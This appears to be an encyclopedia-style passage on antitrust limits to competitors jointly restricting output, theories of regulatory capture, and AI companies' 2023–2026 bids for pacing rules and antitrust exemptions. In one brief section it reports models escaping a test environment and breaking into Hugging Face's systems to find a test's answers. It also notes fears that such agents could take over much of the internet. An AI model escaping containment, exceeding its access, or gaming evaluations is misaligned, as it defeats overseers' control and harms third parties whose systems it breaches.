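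The FTC brought a case against the board, which claimed immunity as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency controlled by active market participants is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of each restraint, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market itself. An unused power to intervene does not meet this requirement. If a state had created the pencil industry's code authority, Hugh Johnson's power to overrule it would not have been enough unless he had reviewed its decisions.

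Justice Alito and two other justices dissented, arguing that a board the legislature had made a state agency was part of the state, and that judges would struggle to decide how many practitioners it takes to control a board. Alito also pointed out that an industry can capture regulators who do not belong to it, and the majority's test does miss this. Officials with no stake in the market can adopt exactly the limit an industry wants and keep their antitrust immunity, because the Supreme Court does not take it away for bad motives. The test is still useful because judges can check who sits on a board much more easily than they can tell whose interests it served.

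### Asking the government for a restraint

Competitors may jointly ask a government to impose a limit that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads that had hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws against heavy trucks. Some of the firm's material appeared under the names of apparently independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence legislation or law enforcement, even if the firms want to destroy their competitors. It reasoned that representative government depends on people being able to tell it what they want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying of executive officials. A union and large coal companies had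 allegedly sought a higher minimum wage at firms that sold coal to a federal agency, a wage that small mines could not afford.

This *Noerr-Pennington* protection does not cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to delay a rival. The protection also depends on who makes the decision. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a maker of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model safety code. Many governments routinely adopted that code, but the Court denied immunity because the association was private.

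*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is the closest precedent for firms that want to restrain output. Lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, and the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal. The lawyers could lobby together for higher fees but not withhold their services to obtain them. Similarly, Pioneer and Parsley could jointly petition the Railroad Commission for production cuts in 2020, but *Noerr-Pennington* would not have protected an agreement to cut output while they waited for an answer.

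### Permission by federal statute

Congress can also let competitors cooperate without ordering them to. It normally has to do so explicitly, since the Supreme Court held in a 1962 case on a natural gas merger that courts should not lightly infer immunity. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for mobilizing industry in emergencies, sets out a procedure:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. According to the U.S. Code, he may then consult industry, labor and other groups about a voluntary agreement. He can delegate this power to officials whom the Senate has confirmed, but they need the Attorney General's approval before they consult firms.
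2. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.
3. Federal officials attend the meetings and have a full transcript made. Participants keep their minutes, communications and other records for five years, and the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect them.
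4. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it with new findings.

A participant that faces an antitrust suit can use the agreement as a defense if it proves that it followed the rules and that its conduct fell within the approved terms. The defense fails if the government did not actively supervise the agreement, or if the plaintiff shows that the participant acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. With the supervision requirement, Congress put a version of *Midcal*'s second condition into a federal statute.

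The threat need not be military. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) notes that the law's definition of national defense includes preparing for and recovering from national emergencies. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had approved a section 708 agreement among nuclear energy companies. The companies may cooperate on every stage of the fuel supply, from mining to reprocessing, while the Justice Department, the FTC and the Energy Department monitor them.

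That agreement is meant to increase supply, and the title of section 708 also refers to expanding production. The President's power to arrange agreements for the national defense does not clearly exclude one that limits output, but a government that used it this way should expect a challenge. Like other forms of immunity, section 708 would do little to prevent defection, since it does not force any firm to join an agreement.

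### National laws and private plans in the European Union

The European Union defers less to its members' laws than American courts do to state laws. A member government may not require or encourage agreements that violate EU competition rules, nor may it leave regulatory decisions to private firms.

A 1923 Italian law created a consortium of match makers, and a committee divided production among its members. After a German producer complained about trouble selling in Italy, the Italian competition authority investigated. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the European Court of Justice ruled that the authority had to disregard a national law that required or encouraged an illegal cartel. If the law had ruled out any competition, the authority could not punish firms for having obeyed it, but could punish them if they continued after the decision to disregard the law became final.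 If the law had only encouraged the cartel or made it easier, firms were also liable for their past conduct, though the authority had to consider reducing their penalty.

Officials encouraged Ireland's beef processors to cut capacity, but no law required it. A consultants' report for the government and the industry had found too much capacity, and in 2002 the ten main processors formed a company to cut it by about a quarter. Some would close their plants, and those that stayed would compensate them through a levy of €2 per animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. The higher rate would discourage the remaining firms from replacing the lost output.

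In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the plan restricted competition by its object, even though the processors wanted to solve a real problem of overcapacity. The Irish competition authority therefore did not have to prove that the plan would harm buyers. The processors could still seek an exemption by proving the plan's benefits, but they dropped the case in 2011.

### An order, a supervised agreement, or neither

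A binding order gives competitors the strongest protection in the United States. When landlords in Berkeley, California, challenged the city's rent ceilings, the Supreme Court held that competitors who all obey the same law have not conspired if the government alone controls the restraint. The U.S. Code shields firms from liability for following an order under the Defense Production Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the European Union, a national order protects firms only until a competition authority's decision to set it aside becomes final.

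A supervised statutory agreement protects firms only while it lasts and only for what it covers. Firms with neither an order nor such an agreement have to defend their restraint under ordinary antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) applies that law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, and if one model failed, its developer and others building similar models would pause. Companies would face little legal risk if each decided for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement could be illegal per se, as a limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors.

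A safety motive might not protect companies that agree to pause from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court refused to consider the engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead allows that judges might treat AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to it. A law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust risk.

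The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. AI companies could learn from such guidance when federal officials were likely to sue, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can seek three times their losses. Without a statute, federal guidance would leave the companies at legal risk, much as the Texas attorney general's informal promise left the operators at Yates.

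## Who gains when the state restricts output: theories and tests of capture

Economists and political scientists have long studied whose interests a restraint serves, though antitrust immunity in the United States does not depend on the answer. They call it regulatory capture when an industry steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. They disagree about how common capture is and what would prove it.

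### Why an industry might want regulation

Most economists once assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and that harmful rules are mistakes or side effects of pursuing some other goal. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their benefit. He listed four things they seek from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because new firms enter the industry to share it.

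Stigler's main example was the federal limit on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. He added that if the purpose had been national defense, a tariff would have served it and left the profit with the Treasury.

Voters put up with such policies because the losses are spread thinly. In the four-firm example, cutting output from 72 units to 45 raises each firm's profit by 182. Buyers lose 1,580 in total from the higher price and the units they no longer buy. If there are 1,000 buyers, each loses less than 2, which hardly makes the issue worth following. Each firm, however, gains enough to spend a good deal on lobbying.

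Stigler also expected politics to change how an industry divides its gains, because small firms have more political influence than their share of output would suggest. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The advantages small producers won in Texas also fit this prediction.

His statistical tests were less impressive. In the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two results suggest lobbying, but the third could reflect concern about road damage. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results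 were not robust. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' version of capture was the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

### Officials who have to please several groups

If an industry got everything it wanted, officials would set the limit at 45 units. The economist Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory in 1976 and predicted a looser limit. The regulator in his model wants political support, which both producers and buyers can give. As the price approaches the monopoly level, a further increase adds almost nothing to profits but still costs buyers money, so the regulator keeps the price below that level.

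An official who gives a dollar of profit the same weight as two dollars of savings for buyers will choose a limit of 60 units, which sell at 40 and earn each firm 450. Sixty units is also the right total if each unit does 30 of damage to third parties. An official balancing interest groups can therefore pick the same number as one preventing harm, so a limit well above the cartel's 45 does not rule out industry influence.

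Peltzman's model also predicts that regulators will favor producers more in slumps and buyers more in booms. The NIRA codes and the crisis cartels fit this prediction but support it only weakly, because a government that favored neither side would also worry more about failing firms in a slump.

By 2022 Peltzman held a less absolute view than Stigler's, according to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. Many small banks closed under the expensive rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

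Bruce Yandle came to a related idea while reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some of their representatives feared he would succeed in getting the rules removed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. Yandle thought that interest groups do best when the "solution" to a widespread public concern happens to move money their way.

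Under the theory, the Baptists may be right about alcohol and may not know who else is on their side. The theory is useful in practice for identifying the details on which the two groups would disagree. A law that punished people for buying alcohol on Sundays might suit the Baptists just as well but would be useless to the bootleggers. For a limit on output, the equivalent details are whether newcomers can get a quota and who keeps the money from the higher price.

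Yandle pointed out that regulators like simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Officials may therefore choose a crude quota that happens to suit an industry because they can administer it, rather than because the industry has captured them.

### Free quotas or a tax

A government can cut output from 72 units to 45 by handing out free quotas or by taxing each unit. With a tax of t per unit, the four firms compete as before but with a unit cost of 10 + t, and their total output is

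4 × (90 − t)/5.

This equals 45 when t is 33.75.

| | Output | Price | Profit of all four firms | Tax revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 72 | 28 | 1,296 | 0 |
| Free quotas | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 0 |
| Tax of 33.75 per unit | 45 | 55 | 506 | 1,519 |

Buyers pay 55 under either policy, and any damage to third parties falls by the same amount. But the firms gain 729 from free quotas and lose 790 from the tax. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that this difference explains why governments so often limit a harmful activity directly, although most economists would rather tax it. In Yohe's summary of their argument (*Polluters' Profits and Political Response*), the firms prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them.

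Firms that receive their quotas free can gain from even a severe limit on output. With a total limit of Q units, the four firms together earn Q × (90 − Q), which exceeds the 1,296 they earn under open competition for every limit between 18 and 72 units. Even a rule that cut their output by 70 percent would leave them better off. Their support for strict regulation would therefore be little evidence that it was needed, and its strictness would not prove that they were sacrificing anything. This assumes that the quotas also bind outsiders.

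The tax hurts the firms only because the government keeps the revenue. If it paid the 1,519 back to them in equal lump sums, unrelated to how much each produced, they would end up with 2,025, the same as under free quotas. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, another comment on the 1975 article, Main and Baird raised a similar objection to the article's example of consumers who harm one another. If people get the tax revenue back at full value, they never prefer quotas.

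A government may also have good reasons to choose a quantity limit. Yohe notes that the usual preference for taxes is not entirely well founded when officials are uncertain about costs or benefits. If they set the tax at 33.75 and the firms' unit cost turns out to be zero instead of 10, output will be 53 units, while a quota would have held it at 45. The quota is safer if exceeding the limit would be very dangerous. But officials could get the same certainty by auctioning the quotas, so giving them away is stronger evidence of capture than using quotas at all. Even then, officials may have to give quotas away to get a useful limit past firms that could otherwise block it.

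### Did a safety rule raise profits?

Rules that only raise costs can also benefit some firms. Suppose a safety rule requires equipment that costs three of the four firms 100 each per period but would cost the fourth, which has an old factory, 400. Each firm was earning 324, so the fourth closes. The other three then earn 506 each before paying for the equipment and 406 after. If the fourth firm had stayed open, they would have earned only 224 each. Whether such a rule benefits the remaining firms therefore depends on how unevenly its costs fall and whether any firm closes.

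Economists have tested this on the American textile industry. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on the dust, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1981. *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) examined the share prices of 14 textile firms over twelve months. If investors expected the rule to raise a firm's profits, its shares should have done better than the overall market's movement would predict. Shares did better than predicted both for firms that used cotton and for firms that used synthetic fibers.

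Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, repeated the test with daily prices around 17 events in the rule's history. No single event had a statistically significant effect. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected either no effect or a loss, and the best estimate was a 23 percent fall in the value of cotton firms. Larger firms had no advantage. This test is better because monthly returns over a year pick up a lot of unrelated news, but its estimate is too imprecise to establish a large loss either.

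*Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 instead of share prices. The firms that survived earned more revenue relative to their capital and spending after 1981 than before, and large firms did better than small ones. One reason may be that mills met the standard by buying modern machinery, which also made them more productive. However, the number of firms fell throughout the period as competition from imports grew, and the weakest would probably have closed even without the rule. A gain from better machinery is not a rent, since it does not depend on restricting supply.

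In *Cotton dust regulation*, Viscusi (1985) found that the cotton dust rule improved workers' health as expected and cost much less than forecast, though still far more than the estimated value of the health gains. He later observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had complied, presumably because the cost of the equipment kept new competitors out.

### What would prove capture

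Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use that last inference as an example of diagnosing capture too quickly. Viscusi's explanation for the firms' silence could be right, but the rule might also have lasted because the public supported it or because American laws are hard to change. They similarly criticize a 1987 study that found safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more and concluded that large firms were using regulation as a weapon. Nearly every rule makes someone better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them even where there was no capture.

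Carpenter and Moss would require a claim of capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest called for, in a form that evidence or argument could refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Meeting this standard in the example with 30 of damage per unit requires showing that the right limit is 60 units, that officials adopted a lower one, say 50, and that the firms' lobbying helped bring it down. Neither an industry's support for a rule nor its profit from one is enough.

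Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, where the public still gains from the regulation but less than it could, from strong capture, where it would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. In the example, the buyers' and firms' gains from trade minus the damage come to 1,728 with no limit and 1,800 with the right limit of 60. A limit of 50 gives 1,750, which is still better than no limit, so the capture is weak. A limit of 45 gives 1,688, which is worse than no limit, so the capture is strong. In their concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter say they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture.

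They also apply the term "capture" to lax rules. If the right limit is 60 units and industry lobbying raises it to 70, the industry has captured the regulator by weakening the regulation.

The third part is usually the hardest to prove. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that we can see lobbying but not its influence, because measuring influence means estimating what officials would have done without the lobbying. Carpenter and Moss consider airline regulation the closest any American case has come to full proof. The agency in charge let no new major airline start up between 1938 and Stigler's 1971 article. But they still find the evidence that the airlines caused this policy incomplete.

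They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases. The standard is reasonable for scholars explaining the past but would be a poor rule for a legislature deciding whether to grant an exemption, because firms rarely record their intentions and the proof may arrive decades too late. A legislature doesn't need to prove bad motives to refuse free quotas or rules that shut out newcomers.

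### The historical schemes by the same standard

| Scheme | Who asked | Who gained | Who paid | Evidence of capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas prorationing | Large operators at first; small ones sought exceptions | Most producers, especially owners of marginal wells | Oil buyers, owners of the best wells | Moderate: limits went well beyond conservation, and small firms' lobbying shaped them |
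| U.S. oil import quotas, 1959 | Independent oil producers | Domestic producers, refiners with quotas | Oil buyers | Fairly strong, mainly on the choice of free quotas |
| NIRA codes | Trade associations, at the government's invitation | Varied by industry | Buyers, firms that would have charged less | Strong on intent, weak on lasting effect |
| California raisin program, 1940 | Growers | Growers | Buyers, mostly in other states | Strong on intent; the rest depends on which public counts |
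| German Potash Act, 1910 | Unclear; the state acted when the syndicate was failing | Mine owners, until new mines used up the profit | Potash buyers | Weak: the industry's part in the law is uncertain |
| European steel quotas, 1980–88 | European Commission, with governments' assent | Mills with high past output | Steel buyers, underused modern mills | Weak: many governments owned or subsidized the mills |
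| Japanese steel guidance, 1965–66 | Steelmakers | Most large steelmakers | Japanese steel buyers | Strong on intent, little on prices |

The import quotas come closest to meeting all three requirements. The official goal of national defense provides a benchmark, Stigler's point about the tariff shows where the policy departed from it, and the independent producers' lobbying meets the third requirement. But the quotas had some defense value, so the case for capture is stronger for how the government limited imports than for its decision to limit them.

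The NIRA left unusually good evidence of what industries wanted, because they had to submit their requests in writing. Officials resisted some of these requests, such as the pencil makers' sales quotas. The price rules that officials allowed are better evidence of capture, though weak compliance limited how much any industry could gain from them.

Whether Texas prorationing counts as capture depends partly on the alternative. Compared with unrestrained drilling, it looks like weak capture, but no one has weighed what it saved in the oil fields against the total that buyers paid in higher prices. The answer also depends on whether "the public" means the state's residents or the whole country's. Because so many buyers were in other states, a high price could benefit Texans while harming the American public as a whole, and the same was true of California's raisins.

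## What AI companies asked governments to enforce, 2023 to 2026

Any case for regulatory capture has to start from what the industry wanted. AI companies have made many of their requests in public, through testimony, open letters and executives' essays. They first asked for licenses and safety tests, and did not ask for help in slowing down until 2026.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also proposed licensing that month. In July Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, asked senators to require testing and auditing. Licensing would have bound newcomers as well as the companies that proposed it, but none of these proposals would have limited how fast AI could improve.

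Congress did not create the agency. In October 2023, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Tests before release

By June 2026 both companies had more detailed plans. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), one of the blueprint's three parts would write recent and pending state laws into federal law under the name "reverse federalism."

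Amodei's plan from the same month copied U.S. aircraft certification. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds. Because this power would apply to individual models, a company whose models kept passing could improve them as fast as it liked.

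The companies disagreed about how much to restrict. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists several of their proposals from that July. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wanted a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later Amodei again asked for mandatory testing. He also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, because both were helping China build powerful open-weight models. The testing would have applied to Anthropic too, but the controls on chips and distillation were aimed at its foreign competitors.

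### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the number reached 1,224 a day later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the full text. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that society might need more time, but that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow the whole field.

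The signers asked only that the U.S. government support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had spoken to many of them, said in an interview that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

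The letter came after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were searching for the answers to a test they were taking.

The signers included many of the people who direct the research, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, but OpenAI said only that the world might need to limit the rate of progress "at some point in the future." Mowshowitz cites a count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first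 day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 267 of the signers on it were anonymous.

According to experts cited by Nolan, the companies turned to the government because any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. They wanted a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem of defection. Geoff Penington, one of the signers from OpenAI, also expected antitrust trouble.

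The government was already controlling some releases case by case. In the two months before the letter, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. According to Nolan, the administration was controlling releases with few rules and little transparency. The companies therefore had reason to want predictable rules even if they did not want to slow down.

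### Amodei's three steps

Pressure for coordination grew in early September, some of it from officials. On September 4 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on advanced AI. The lawmakers urged the companies to work together and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Two days later Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

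On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees' letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. He argued this partly because, since the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps.

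1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** They would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress." Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
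3. **International coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of the other leading companies. It did not commit to slowing down on its own. Under the plan, limits on speed would come from the second step, which would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage."

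Pacing, as Amodei defined it, would let companies keep training models but require them to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would have to confirm that they had. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That may be a bigger request than it sounds, because if models would otherwise reach those levels in one year, one extra year would halve the average rate of progress and two would cut it by two-thirds. Amodei still expected that progress would "still seem fast."

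Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. But they had promised very little. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, all publicly agreed with Amodei, but mentioned no limit or date that any of them accepted. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence." This reads more like a promise to show that OpenAI's work was safe than a promise to slow it down.

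### The antitrust exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate "or at least enable" discussions among the companies, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year senators had already secured, at least for a time, a similar narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill.

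Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for safety conversations might let companies compare test results and discuss how to respond, but it would not clearly cover an agreement to develop AI more slowly. The second step of Amodei's plan includes limits on speed, so without a government order it would probably need the broader exemption.

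The administration refused. "Moat-digging" comes from business slang, in which a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had made the same accusation three days after the essay appeared. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies which wanted both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry." He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but companies had good reason to take the warning seriously because his agency could sue them.

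Huamani reports that Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the companies wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Ferguson worried that the rules would protect the leading companies, while Trump expected strong rules to ruin them. These objections are hard to reconcile, unless Ferguson meant rules that mostly burden newcomers and Trump meant rules that stop the leaders from selling their best products.

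Congress looked little more promising. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. Several Democratic leaders and candidates wanted sweeping AI regulation, but most Republicans sided with Trump.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok sued the companies that make them. The users filed in the federal district court for the Northern District of California and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the other three executives responded.

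As Huamani explains, the users argue that a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions because the models will improve more slowly than they would under competition. This is an unusual harm to allege in a case about restricting output, since the users do not claim that the companies will sell fewer subscriptions. Suppose a $20 subscription would have become 40 percent more useful over a year but becomes only 20 percent more useful because of an agreement. The subscriber still gets a better product at the same price, but by the plaintiffs' reasoning has lost the other 20 percent.

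The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to a private agreement made without an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through agreements among themselves.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of publicly agreeing to slow down together. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement. The lack of any stated limit or date could make this harder to prove. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) also described the case soon after the filing, but it is unclear whether a judge has ruled on any part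 of it since.

### The White House accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had started using "super intelligence" to mean AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones.

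1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
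4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord created no new legal requirements, but it left open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

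The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators but is less demanding. An auditor can visit once a year and read what the company provides, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access can watch a model being trained and notice problems the company has not reported. None of the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires that kind of access.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The administration thus encouraged them to cooperate after refusing to exempt them from antitrust law. Meetings about how to test models carry much less legal risk than an agreement on the speed of development. The accord would not protect such an agreement, just as Ickes's encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

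### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from coordination among companies to legislation. He outlined a federal law based on five principles:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing the frontier of AI.

The first three principles would tell the government and the public more about what companies are doing. The fourth concerns full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and train their own successors, and each generation could build the next faster than people could follow. A limit on this would restrict how a company does its research, even if the company never sold the resulting model. The fifth principle is broader, since capabilities can also grow quickly when people do most of the research.

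Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development. He thought doing so was infeasible and would sacrifice great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build the technology first. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what he called first steps toward following the other principles voluntarily.

Amodei thought a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling," so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In 2025 he had fought an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. This would give them less legal protection than many industries seek in return for accepting regulation.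 To restrain China, he supported the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

### What each proposal would require

| Proposal | Would it bind rivals? | Would it limit output or speed? | Would it need an antitrust exemption? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing, 2023 | Yes | It could keep models off the market | No, if an agency decides |
| Mandatory testing, June 2026 | Yes, above a computing threshold | It could block models that fail | No |
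| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No | Not yet; it asks for tools to do so later | No |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Only if governments require them | No, only disclosure and checking | No |
| Coordination among companies, September 2026 | Only those that join | Yes | Very likely, unless the government sets the limit |
| International coordination, September 2026 | Yes, if governments enforce it | Possibly | No, if governments set the terms |
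| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No, only controls and audits | Not for its four layers |
| November principles 1 to 3 | Yes | Mostly disclosure and testing | No |
| November principles 4 and 5 | Yes | Yes | No, if the law sets the limit |

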